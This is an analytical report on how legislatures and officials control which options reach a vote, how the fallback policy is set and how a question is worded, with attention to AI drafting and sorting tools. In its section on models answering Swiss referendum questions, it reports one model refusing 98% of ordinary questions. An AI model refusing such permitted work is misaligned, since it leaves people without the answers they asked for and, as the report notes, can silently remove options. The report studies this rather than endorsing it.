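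When current policy is 20, gatekeeping hurts the chair as well as the majority. Both the chair and the median legislator would prefer 35, but the chair expects any bill to end at 50 and blocks it. If the chair instead had an ordinary veto over the final text, members would know that the chair accepts anything up to 40, which is as close to the chair's preferred policy of 30 as current policy is. They would pass 40, leaving the median legislator 20 points better off and the chair no worse off.

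| Current policy | Chair's distance from current policy | Chair's distance from 50 | Result if the chair is a gatekeeper | Result if the chair has a final veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 38 | 8 | 20 | 38 | 38 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

*Gatekeeping*, a theoretical paper that compares several two-stage procedures, also concludes, more generally, that a legislature does better to give an actor veto power than gatekeeping power. A plausible reason legislatures choose gatekeeping anyway is to save time, which the model leaves out. A chamber that receives thousands of bills cannot debate them all and then let someone veto the results.

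### The committee's second veto

Committees in Congress have often had both powers. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) begin by observing that gatekeeping is weak on its own, because once a committee releases a bill, the full chamber can amend it into something the committee likes less than current policy.

A committee can still block the chamber's changes to a bill after the chamber passes it. If the House and the Senate pass different versions, they can send delegates to a conference to agree on one text, which each chamber must then accept or reject without amendment. The delegates come mainly from the committees that handled the bill, so a committee that dislikes the changes can refuse to agree and leave current policy in place.

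Members who expect that refusal vote differently earlier on. Suppose that current policy is 20 and the chair releases a bill for 35. An amendment to 50 would normally win, but members expect the chair to kill the amended bill in conference. The median legislator prefers 35 to 20 and so votes against the amendment despite liking it. An amendment to 39 is safe, because the chair still prefers 39 to current policy. Members who seem to be respecting the committee's expertise may be making this kind of calculation.

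Shepsle and Weingast checked who attended the conferences of 1981 to 1983, leaving out a few exceptionally large budget bills. Almost every delegate belonged to a committee responsible for the bill. Most laws passed without a conference, but nearly all major ones went through one. Congress now holds far fewer conferences, and party leaders negotiate many of the final texts, so committees have less control over the second veto than they did then.

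### Parties as gatekeepers

In Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's cartel theory of gatekeeping, the majority party takes the offices that control the agenda, such as the speakership and the committee chairs, and expects the people who hold them to block bills that would hurt the party before they reach a vote. Cox and McCubbins say in *Setting the Agenda* that American parties specialise in controlling what members vote on because it is hard to control how they vote.

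Blocking alone can move policy a long way when there are many issues. Suppose the median legislator wants policy at 50 on each of four issues, the majority party's median is 30, and current policies stand at 20, 40, 60 and 80. If the chamber votes on all four, every policy moves to 50. If the party blocks bills on the first two issues, the policies end at 20, 40, 50 and 50, and their average is 40. Every bill that passed set policy exactly where the median legislator wanted it, so the recorded votes would not show the party's influence.

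How a party uses the agenda depends on how much its members agree. In a divided party, senior members want strong rights to block bills because they fear what their colleagues might propose. A united party can give its leaders more power to push bills through. The theory also holds that a good legislative record improves the party's reputation and helps its members win re-election. Evidence for the effect on re-election is weak. The *Appendix* to *Agenda Control and Electoral Success in the U.S. House* reports no direct effect of agenda control on majority members' election results. Party leaders may still block bills because they believe it helps their members get re-elected.

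Cox and McCubbins measure gatekeeping with the roll rate. A bill rolls a party if it passes even though most of that party's members vote against it. A majority party that controls the agenda should rarely let such a bill reach a vote, and in Congress it rarely does. Shor and Kistner (2023) report in *Comparing Leviathans* that fewer than 0.5% of final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021 rolled the majority party.

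### What roll rates can prove

Keith Krehbiel has long argued that legislators' own preferences explain most of what scholars attribute to parties. *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (Krehbiel 2007) models a chamber whose members have party labels but vote only on their preferences, with some randomness. Krehbiel found that roll rates overstate the influence of parties, especially the majority party, and that data from the US House fit the model.

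Preferences can produce unequal roll rates even without a gatekeeper. Suppose nobody blocks any bills and every bill moves policy to 50. The majority party's median is 40 and the minority party's is 80. A bill rolls the majority party only if current policy is between 30 and 50, where the party's median member is closer to current policy than to 50. It rolls the minority party if current policy is anywhere between 50 and 100. If current policies are spread evenly along the scale, the minority party's roll rate is two and a half times the majority's.

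The majority party's roll rate in this example is still 20%, far above the real figure. But *Parties, agendas, and roll rates* reports that chance alone would produce rates about as low as those Cox and McCubbins observed. The paper adds that a majority party may sometimes arrange its own roll, for instance when its leaders want an unpopular but necessary bill to pass on the other party's votes.

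Changes in power or procedure make better tests than the level of the roll rate. Republicans won the House in 1994 after 40 years of Democratic control, and Carson, Monroe and Robinson found that Republican leaders then used the agenda much as Democratic leaders had. This supports cartel theory, but the election also changed who sat in the House and therefore what its median member wanted.

State legislatures offer cleaner comparisons. Shor and Kistner describe a study by Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins of two states that changed their rules. In both, the roll rate was higher under rules that guaranteed bills a committee vote and, if they passed, a vote in the full chamber. Other researchers found lower roll rates in chambers whose committees can block bills, and weaker gatekeeping where a majority can pull a bill out of committee. These findings suggest that the rules matter as well as legislators'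 preferences.

Neither cartel theory nor the list of formal rules predicts that Republican majorities are rolled more often than Democratic ones. Shor and Kistner collected 687,415 floor votes from all 50 state legislatures between 2011 and 2023. On average, Republican majorities were rolled 1.6% of the time and Democratic majorities 0.4%. The gap also appears within single chambers. In the New Hampshire House, the majority's roll rate fell from 4.5% under Republicans to 0.9% under Democrats, then rose to 20% when Republicans returned.

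All these studies are limited because researchers can count only the votes that took place. Shor and Kistner's data include more than a million bills, and the typical one died without a vote. Harbridge found that cooperation between the parties fell steeply in Congress's recorded votes, but changed little over 30 years when measured in ways that did not depend on which bills reached a vote. Part of the apparent change in what members want may therefore be a change in what leaders allow them to vote on. The rule changes are good evidence that gatekeeping affects results, but no one has a reliable estimate of how many bills with majority support it stops.

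### The Epstein files petition

In the US House, 218 of the 435 members can sign a discharge petition to force a vote on a bill that a committee or the leadership is holding back. Gatekeeping would be harmless if any majority could rescue its bill this way. Cox and McCubbins regard that as a theoretical benchmark because it ignores how hard it is to organise a majority against its own leaders.

Members who petition to release a bill risk retaliation. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) recounts that Joseph Cannon, speaker from 1903 to 1911, reportedly punished disloyal members by refusing to schedule their bills. The effort may also be wasted. Shepsle and Weingast noted that bills rescued by petition had almost never become law. They attributed this to the committee's second veto, which comes later in the process and which a petition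 does not remove.

A petition in 2025 overcame both problems. Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted to make the Justice Department release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who had died in jail in 2019. House leaders would not schedule their bill and pointed to a committee's ongoing investigation. All 214 Democrats and four Republicans eventually signed the petition. Adelita Grijalva, who had won a special election seven weeks earlier, added the 218th signature on 12 November, the day she took her oath.

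Six days later the House passed the bill 427 to 1. The Senate accepted the same text without a recorded vote, so the bill didn't have to go to a conference committee, where someone could have stopped it. The president signed it the next day.

More than 200 members voted for a bill they had not been willing to bring to a vote. Some had changed their minds after President Trump dropped his opposition two days before. Others may have disliked the bill but not wanted to vote against it in public. The margin therefore overstates support for the bill in September, when the petition opened. Leaders might block a bill that would pass easily because gatekeeping spares their members a vote that would either anger constituents or embarrass the party.

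### Sorting amendments and consultation replies

Unlike a committee chair who refuses to schedule a bill, officials who use AI to sort proposals may block one without knowing that it exists.

The Italian Senate uses AI to handle amendments, which can be very numerous. In 2015 one senator used software to produce some 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. Stokel-Walker reports that the Senate's AI tool groups similar amendments, finds overlaps and flags possible attempts to delay a bill, so staff can compare the substance faster than by hand.

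An amendment could disappear from such a system at two points. First, the tool might group it with others that use nearly the same words, and staff might then read only one amendment from the group. In the children's apps example, staff could easily miss a proposal for labels without identity cards because it was grouped with one for labels with them, although Bolat would vote for the first and against the second. Second, the tool might flag a serious amendment as a delaying tactic because its author had submitted many others.

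Grouping mistakes matter more where one vote can decide several amendments. Italian parliamentary practice allows this for amendments with the same content, a technique called the "kangaroo" because it jumps over the rest. Staff still compare the texts, and the Senate describes its grouping tool as an aid to that work. But if the presiding officer relied on the tool's groups when applying the technique, an error could remove an amendment before any member voted on it.

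The UK government's Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations into themes. The government says that in a review of the water sector, the tool sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. The government also estimates that wider use could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

Twenty-two hours allows less than two seconds per reply, so the experts cannot have read them all. At about 80 seconds per reply, they could have checked around 1,000. If 20 of the 50,000 people proposed the same unusual reform, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have only a 33% chance of including any of those 20 proposals.

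Rare proposals are therefore the most likely to be left out. A list of themes has to be short to be useful, and 20 replies may be too few to be listed as a separate theme. Twenty replies proposing a reform to water companies' ownership could be grouped under "concerns about company performance", and a minister would then see what people dislike but not what they want instead. The replies would still be in the archive, but the option would be missing from the summary that officials use to draft the menu.

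Tired officials who read thousands of replies by hand also miss things, and they rarely measure how many. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes are accurate, and that officials should disclose when they have used AI. A useful check would include a random sample of replies as well as those that were hard for the tool to classify. An operator can also ask for a separate list of every concrete proposal, so that those made by only a few people are not left out of the summary.

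### Models that vote No

An operator might go further and ask a model which options should be on the menu. A model biased toward current policy would then be a gatekeeper much like the committee chair.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine leading models to answer Yes or No to the proposals in 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. He asked each model in all four of Switzerland's national languages, using the official information in that language. The main results are eight models' answers to a short summary in German. The ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 98% of those questions.

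Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%), and Mistral Large voted No on 40 (83%). The other six models did not differ significantly from an even split. GPT-5.4 voted Yes on 23 proposals and matched the popular vote on all but one, so Swiss voters approved about half of the proposals.

Aversion to change explains the two models' answers better than a left-right bias does. Barmettler separated proposals for progressive change from proposals for conservative change. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

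The preference for no change was not stable, however. The table gives the share of Yes answers in each language for five of the eight models:

| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |

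Mistral answered No to most proposals in German and Yes to most in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Llama approved nearly everything in Italian. When Grok was given the full text, including arguments for and against, its share of Yes answers rose from 6% to 25%, but that figure covers only the 36 votes on which it gave an answer.

Barmettler tested voting, which is a different task from drafting. A model that rejects 45 of 48 reforms may still write 15 good ones if asked. The experiment also used fixed settings and required a one-word answer, while a person drafting a menu would let the model explain its reasoning. Some models may have memorized the results of past referendums from their training data. That could explain why GPT-5.4 closely matched the voters, but not why Grok rejected proposals that had passed.

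The results apply more directly to screening. Suppose an operator gives a model the 60 options on children's apps, asks whether the state should adopt each one, and keeps those that get a Yes. If the models behaved as they did on the Swiss proposals in German, GPT-5.4 would keep about 29 options, Mistral about 10, and Grok about 4. The option of making no change would be on the menu in every case, since it needs nobody's approval.

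Refusals could do the same damage less visibly. Gemini refused to answer 98% of the short German questions, but only 13% when it was given the full text. A program that treats a missing answer as a No would have rejected nearly every option because the descriptions were too short.

An operator can avoid much of this by having the model check only whether an option is lawful, specific and different from the others. The option's merits should be left to the ratifier, because people can oppose a reform and still think voters should have the chance to decide on it. The operator can also test a model by describing the same two policies twice and changing only which of them is current law. If the model favours whichever policy is labelled current law, it should not be choosing what reaches the vote.

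### Who can answer for a missing option

When House leaders held back the Epstein bill, it had a number, sponsors and a published text. Reporters could ask the speaker why he would not schedule it, and members knew what they were petitioning for. An option that disappears during AI drafting may have no sponsor and no text, which leaves nothing to petition for. The official can truthfully say they rejected nothing, because the model never wrote the option or a sorting tool merged it with another.

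Human gatekeeping is sometimes less visible. A party can drop an idea in a private meeting before anyone drafts a bill, and a chair does not have to give the real reason for refusing a hearing. Even if an investigator questions everyone who was at the meeting, they may remember it differently or have reasons to lie.

An AI system can leave a much fuller record than a closed meeting, provided the operator keeps one. An investigator with the same version of the model can also rerun the process to find out why an option is missing, which is impossible with a meeting. But someone first has to suspect that an option is missing, and by then the vote may be over.

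Officials should therefore be answerable for omissions, including unintended ones. A named official could sign the final menu and state which options the process removed, which is roughly a committee chair's responsibility now.

### A right to add an option

Explanations do not put an option back on the menu, so people other than the gatekeeper need a way to do it themselves. A discharge petition suits the committee of three in the children's apps example. If the menu offers only no change and blocking, Bolat will sign a petition to restore labels because they are his favourite option, and Aigul will sign because blocking would otherwise win, which gives the petition a majority.

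Some state legislatures guarantee every bill a vote, which protects ideas that cannot attract a majority in advance. This also takes a great deal of time, and few electorates could vote on 60 options. A more practical rule for an AI-generated menu is to let a fixed number of members or citizens add an option before the menu is final.

That number should be lower than it might first seem, because few people rank a compromise first. Only 11 of the 100 parents rank labels first, although labels would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. If the rule requires 20 signatures, labels return only if some supporters of no change sign for their second choice. They have good reason to sign, but only if they foresee that blocking would otherwise win. With a threshold of 10, the parents who rank labels first could bring the option back themselves. A threshold that low will also let in more options,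 so it works best with a voting rule that does not split the vote between similar ones.

The right also has to cover proposals the AI system never produced. A rule that only restores rejected options would still leave the menu limited by the system's omissions. Sponsors should be able to submit their own text, with help from a drafting office if they need it.

Finally, the option must reach the ballot in the form its sponsors approved. Bills forced out of committee by discharge petition used to fail because the committee had another chance to stop them. An operator who can edit the menu after a petition is signed has the same chance. Unless the rules require the sponsors' consent to any change, the operator could accept a petition for a plain labels option and then merge it into one that combines labels with identity cards.

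## Fixing what happens if the proposal is refused

Voters judge a proposal partly by comparing it with the fallback, the policy that applies if they refuse. The fallback is often current policy, but a law can instead specify that funding stops, that an old formula applies or that last year's budget continues. The worse the fallback looks, the worse a proposal voters will accept to avoid it.

### The setter model

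Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) sets out the standard model of a take-it-or-leave-it vote. One body, such as a school board, has the sole right to propose a budget. People vote yes or no under a closed rule, meaning nobody can amend the proposal. If they refuse it, a fallback set by law applies, and the board cannot change that fallback. In the basic version, everyone votes, and the board knows what every voter wants and tries to spend as much as possible.

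Suppose that voters have symmetric preferences, so each dislikes a budget 10 points too high exactly as much as one 10 points too low. Let *q* be the fallback, *x* a higher proposal and *m* the median voter's ideal. A voter prefers the proposal if their ideal is above the midpoint between *q* and *x*. If ties count as yes, the proposal therefore passes as long as the median voter is at or above that midpoint:

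(*q* + *x*)/2 ≤ *m*, or *x* ≤ 2*m* − *q*

If preferences are symmetric, the highest proposal that passes is as far above the median voter's ideal as the fallback is below it. Romer and Rosenthal proved, without assuming symmetry, that lowering a fallback that is already below the median ideal never reduces the budget the setter can get.

With a median ideal of 50, the formula gives these results. The last column is for a setter who wants 70 and no more:

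| Fallback | Highest proposal that passes | Median voter's distance from it | Result if the setter wants 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 (no gain) | 0 | 50 |

A school board can get a larger budget when it is guaranteed less money if voters reject its proposal. With a guarantee of 40, it can get only 60, but with no guarantee it can get 100, because voters will pay a great deal to keep the schools open. Taxpayers who try to control the board by requiring it to seek approval for all its spending may therefore end up with a larger budget than if they had let it spend 40 without asking.

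When the fallback is 20 and the board wins 80, the median voter, who wants 50, gains nothing, because both are 30 points away. Everyone who wants less than 50 would have been better off with the fallback. If someone could propose 50, it would beat 80 in a two-way vote, but only the board can make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal compare this to a monopoly that keeps competitors out of a market. In *When Voters Make Laws*, Garrett and McCubbins give the example of voters who must choose between overcrowded schools and whatever bond measure the school district puts on the ballot.

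The formula assumes that refusal means the same thing to everyone, which is often untrue. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a plan to replace an old bridge. Suppose three residents would accept spending up to 90, 70 and 80 rather than keep the old bridge. The highest budget that wins two votes is 80. The resident whose limit is 80 decides the result, even if the one whose limit is 70 has the middle view on how much to spend. If the old bridge were in worse condition, all three limits would rise and the department could build something more expensive. Yet the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be once the town has decided to replace it.

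### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was an unusually good test of the model because the fallback in its school districts depended on decisions made decades earlier. The state let each district raise a certain amount in tax without a vote, but a district needed its voters' approval to spend more. Romer and Rosenthal describe this amount, with some simplification, as a base from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. By 1971 it was about 25 times its original size, but a district that started with a very small base could still have too little to run its schools, and many districts had no base at all.

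If the median voter got the budget they wanted, the figure from 1916 would have no effect on current spending. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, tested this using votes on 1971–72 school budgets in 111 districts. They controlled for family income, the number of students per family and how much each extra dollar of school spending cost a household in tax. The boards' first proposals averaged $957 per student.

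The fallback mattered most at the point where schools would have to close, which Ladha and colleagues estimated at $211 per student. Boards with a fallback just below that level proposed 14.3% more than boards with a fallback just above it, though the 95% range is wide, from about 4% to 25%. In some places, schools did stay closed for months after voters refused a budget.

Above $211, the formula predicts that proposals will fall as the fallback rises, but they rose by about 1.8% for every 10% increase. In a district whose fallback was twice the closure level, the estimated proposal was nearly as high as in a district facing closure. The Oregon data therefore support the claim that a board gains from the threat of closure, but they do not show that every reduction in the fallback helps the board.

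Ladha and colleagues also estimated what voters believed about the fallback. Each district received state aid whether or not its budget passed, so the aid was part of the fallback. But voters acted as if about 97% of it did not exist, and the estimate was imprecise enough that they may have ignored all of it. The average district received $229 per student in aid, more than the $211 it needed to stay open. If voters had counted the aid, they would have seen that almost no district faced closure.

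This mistake added about 30% to the average budget, because an extra dollar of state aid led to an extra dollar of school spending and no cut in local taxes. Where ignoring the aid also made closure look likely, boards could propose another 14.3%.

The researchers inferred these beliefs from budgets and did not interview voters, so they cannot rule out that boards spend grants in full for reasons unrelated to what voters know. The earlier *Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) produced nearly the same estimates, but it used the same basic model of spending, so it adds little independent support.

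### A safety net for schools

In May 1987 Oregon voters changed the fallback by approving a measure that let a school district whose request failed continue to raise as much in property tax as voters had last approved. It passed with 55.5% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reports that 19 districts used this "safety net" after defeats in August, and another 18 after votes on 15 September.

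Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the change to test the model again. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

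This is better evidence than comparing districts in one year, because a district with a low base from 1916 may differ from its neighbours in many other ways. But a change that affects a whole state at once can coincide with other changes, such as a shift in the economy or in attitudes to tax.

A fallback based on last year's budget can also preserve the results of earlier threats. Suppose that the median voter wants 50, but the board used a fallback of zero to win 90. If a safety net then sets the fallback at last year's budget, the fallback becomes 90. The board can no longer win an increase, but it will never propose a return to 50, so the budget stays at 90 and only inflation reduces its real value. At 4% a year, 90 would be worth about 74 after five years.

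By 1989, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989). The legislature proposed giving them new bases that could grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. Voters rejected this by 58.9% to 41.1%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*. The new bases would have made school closures an even weaker threat, but they would also have let taxes rise without voters' consent. The result does not show which effect mattered more to voters, if either did.

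### What limits the setter

Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Real setters do not know exactly who will vote. Of the 111 Oregon boards, 42 lost their first vote, and none would have lost if they had known. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per student would cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

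Uncertain turnout, which Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, added to the model, can make a setter either more cautious or bolder. Suppose that the median ideal among people who turn out is equally likely to be 45 or 55. The board wants the highest budget on average and has one chance to propose it:

| Fallback | Proposal that is sure to pass | Proposal that passes half the time | Average budget from the riskier proposal | Board's choice |
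|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 90 | 55 | 70 |
| 30 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 70 | 55 | 70 |

When the fallback is 40, the board loses less if its proposal is refused, so it risks proposing more than it would with a fallback of 30, although the average budget is lower. This could help explain why proposals in Oregon rose with the fallback in districts where closure was not a threat.

Setters may also want less than the model assumes. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that the person proposing a school budget often sincerely believes in more spending, and that people who give their time to serve on a board probably care about schools more than most. Such a setter might want 70 rather than 100, and would gain nothing from a fallback below 30. A setter who shares the median voter's ideal would propose 50 whatever the fallback.

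A threat also has to be believable. If the US Congress passes no spending bill in time, the law cuts much of the government's funding to zero. In principle, the committee that writes these bills could use this to demand almost anything. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, argue that it usually cannot, because its own members would hate to see the agencies close. Congress instead used to pass temporary funding at the lower of last year's level and the level in the new bills, a custom that Kiewiet and McCubbins describe as insurance against extortion by the committee. But a custom is weaker protection than a law, and in 2025 Congress let funding lapse for 43 days.

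When Oregon voters refused a budget, the board could ask again. Of the 42 boards that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2%. All 42 had won by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure came nearer, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds. Repeated votes therefore gave voters less bargaining power than one might expect.

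The setter can be weaker when an approved policy becomes the fallback for the next vote. In an example from *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010), three legislators divide 10 units of benefit. The setter currently has 3, the second member 3 and the third 4. If they vote only once, the setter can propose 7, 3 and 0, and the second member votes yes because they lose nothing.

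If the setter can return with another proposal, the second member should refuse any division that leaves the third with nothing. The third member would then lose nothing by voting for a new division of 10, 0 and 0. The second member therefore protects the third, and the best the setter can get is 4, 3 and 3. This applies to policies that legislators can revise, such as taxes, but not to a decision they can make only once. It also requires voters to think ahead, which is easier in a small legislature than in a large electorate.

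### When one system writes both the proposal and the forecast

Voters respond to what they believe the fallback is. An AI system that drafts a policy menu can also write the explanation of what will happen if nobody approves anything. The Kazakh parliament, for example, plans to use its drafting platform for such forecasts. The argument below is inferred from the setter model and the Oregon results, neither of which involved AI.

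Suppose a town votes on how much to spend on online-safety lessons, and the median voter wants 50. If voters refuse the proposal, the town will still spend 20 of its own money and a state grant will add 20, so the true fallback is 40. But the official gave the AI system only the town's accounts, so the AI's page lists the fallback as 20. Oregon's voters seem to have made a similar error.

Voters who knew about the grant would accept at most 60, while those who believe the page will accept up to 80. If the town proposes 80 and wins, the result is 30 points from the median voter's ideal, when refusal would have been only 10 points away. Approval therefore harms the median voter and everyone else who wants less than 60, who together make up at least half the town, even though a majority voted for it freely.

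In this model, each point by which the forecast understates the fallback raises the highest proposal the setter can get passed by one point. The error matters when the town proposes between 60 and 80. It would do no harm if the town proposed 55, because that would pass anyway and most voters would welcome it. The forecast therefore needs the closest checking when the proposal is ambitious.

An overly optimistic forecast can also hurt voters. If the true fallback is 20 but the page lists it as 45, voters will accept no more than 55. They will refuse a proposal of 60 and end up with 20, which leaves the median voter 30 points from their ideal instead of 10.

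Sceptical voters have some protection, because they can learn something from the proposal itself. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) studies the case in which only the setter knows the fallback. *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) makes the setter unsure what voters want as well, and finds that proposals are lower and pass more often than when voters know the fallback. A plausible reason is that a setter who really fears refusal has more to lose and will ask for less, so a modest proposal makes the warning more believable.

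This protection depends on voters knowing that the setter has an interest in the forecast. They may not suspect a forecast that comes from a computer and looks like neutral background, and the official may not either. In the example, nobody lied, and a reviewer who checked every line of the proposal would still have missed the grant.

### Writing the fallback before the options

The fallback should be set in law before anyone asks the AI system for options. Otherwise, an official who has seen the options can choose a fallback that makes their preferred option look attractive. The law should specify any details a forecaster would otherwise have to guess. For example, it could read, "If voters approve no option, this year's budget continues for 12 months, including all state grants." The brief can then quote that sentence, so the system doesn't need to invent a fallback.

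A law can provide that a town keeps its existing flood wall if a proposal is refused, but it can't fix all the consequences, which depend partly on how high the river rises. Someone still has to forecast those consequences, and it should not be the operator that drafts the options. An audit or budget office could make the forecast, and should finish it before seeing the proposals.

The forecaster can use AI too, but a second model is not an adequate check on the first if both work from the same incomplete accounts, so the forecaster needs to collect the data independently. Opponents of the proposal should also be able to check the forecast before the vote, because they have the strongest motive to find a missing grant. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia, 1992) supports using outside sources, which can help poorly informed voters when a single setter controls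 the proposal.

The forecast should include a range, and the menu can show what the range means for each proposal. In the lessons example, a voter who wants 50 should accept a budget of 70 only if the fallback is below 30 (2 × 50 − 70). If the forecast runs from 25 to 45, refusing is better for this voter across most of that range. If voters see only the low end, 70 looks like a good offer. The menu can include the same calculation for people who want 40 or 60, since nobody knows exactly where the median voter is.

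Whoever writes the law must also choose between a harsh fallback and a mild one. A mild fallback, such as last year's budget, protects voters from threats but favours inaction. If the setter likes current policy, they can propose nothing, even after most people want a change. Voters also lose little by refusing, so they may reject a useful reform over a minor fault.

A harsh fallback forces legislators to act. US farm price supports are an unusual case; Kiewiet and McCubbins note that they revert to levels from a 1938 law that are much higher than current ones, so legislators who want to avoid those prices have to pass something. In the 1970s, members of Congress who wanted to cut waste proposed reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could have the opposite effect for programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, because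 the threat of losing the programme would help an agency win a larger budget if it controlled the proposal.

The choice of fallback should depend on who else can make proposals. If one operator writes the only option, a mild fallback is safer. If members or citizens can add their own options, a harsh fallback is less dangerous, because someone can propose 50 and defeat 80. An intermediate choice is to continue current policy for a year and require a new vote before the year ends. This keeps the schools open, and a setter who is content with current policy cannot rely on it lasting indefinitely.

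## Wording the question

After the options and the fallback are settled, someone has to write the title and question that voters see. Few voters read the full text of a law, so those one or two sentences may be all a voter knows about it. The same law can win different shares of the vote under two descriptions that are both accurate.

### How a sentence moves votes

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 8, a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage. Supporters had gathered signatures under a title about limiting marriage, but the attorney general's ballot title was about eliminating same-sex couples' right to marry. Hastings and Cann later tested the effect of wording by showing people one of two titles. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 39% voted yes when the title described what some people would lose ("Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry"), and slightly more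 than 50% did so when it described a purpose that supporters claimed ("Protect Marriage").

Other effects are smaller. In *What Can Ballot Initiatives Defending Abortion Rights Tell Us About Public Opinion*, Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, measured support for laws that involve parents in a minor's decision to have an abortion. Support was 6 to 7 points lower when the question used ballot language and stressed what the law would change.

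A question can also favour one side by naming only that side. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Ford, Johns and Garry (2021), in *Would the Scots vote for independence?*, randomly gave 2,837 Scots one of three questions. Support for independence was above 50% when the question began "Do you agree". When the question offered a choice between remaining in the United Kingdom and leaving it, support was below the 44.7% that independence received in the 2014 referendum. Support with the Yes/No question used in 2014 was between the two.

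The gap between the highest and lowest figures was only just statistically significant. The words "remain" and "leave" reminded Scots of Brexit, so the experiment measured more than the effect of naming both sides. Ford and colleagues say that such tests show the direction of an effect better than its size.

Leaving out current law can mislead people about what they are changing. In 2016 Pennsylvania's legislature wanted to raise the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The question planned for the May primary gave both ages, but the one on the November ballot gave only 75. A voter who did not know about the existing limit could think the amendment, which passed narrowly, would introduce one.

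A single word can evoke attitudes that have little to do with the proposal. In *Declaration of Dr. Hillary C. Shulman*, Shulman (2025) told Idaho's Supreme Court that an initiative's official cost statement would prejudice voters because it mentioned "Medicaid" and "prisoners". She was an expert witness for one side, and she predicted this effect without measuring it.

Difficult text affects votes even when it is neutral. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* describes a study of 40 real ballot items that had received little media coverage. Voters who knew little about an item relied on their feelings, including how well they understood the text, so a confusing question can lose a measure votes it would otherwise have won.

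Supporters can also hide a measure's effect from voters. In November 2026 Californians voted on a one-time tax on billionaires and on two other measures. Either of those two would have cancelled the tax if it had won more votes than the tax did. James Adams, a political scientist at UC Davis, told Riquelmy in *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures* that supporters of the two measures had carefully disguised this effect. He said he had been unsure how to vote himself.

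### When campaigns weaken the effect

An error in California in 2010 made it possible to test how ballot wording affects real votes. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language for two propositions, but Fresno County didn't make them, so its voters read the old wording while the rest of the state read the new one. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) compared the results in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. They found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about state and local tax revenue. They found no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law and drew a vigorous campaign.

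Fresno may differ from other counties in ways the comparison missed, and a small effect on Proposition 23 could have gone undetected. But wording plausibly matters less to voters who have other information. Voters can learn a lot about a measure from the endorsements of well-known groups, for example, whatever its title.

A policy menu about app labels is more likely to resemble Proposition 22 than Proposition 23. Someone should check the wording of a vote more carefully when it attracts less public attention.

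### From Yes/No to Remain/Leave

The United Kingdom tests referendum questions before Parliament decides their wording. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, must report on whether voters will understand a proposed question. The Independent Commission on Referendums, a group of 12 people from different sides of recent referendums, considered the process rigorous by international standards, according to Sceptical Scot's *Reforming referendums* (2018).

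In 2013 the Electoral Commission tested a question on whether the United Kingdom "should be a member of the European Union". The Irish Times reported in *Some British voters do not know they are in EU* that some participants did not know the country was already a member. The Commission offered Parliament two replacements, both using the word "remain". One had the answers Yes and No, and the other let voters choose between remaining and leaving. The Commission had not had time to test the second version fully.

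The government's 2015 bill used the Yes/No version: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Commission hired a research agency, which held five focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. It also consulted campaigners, academics and experts on plain language.

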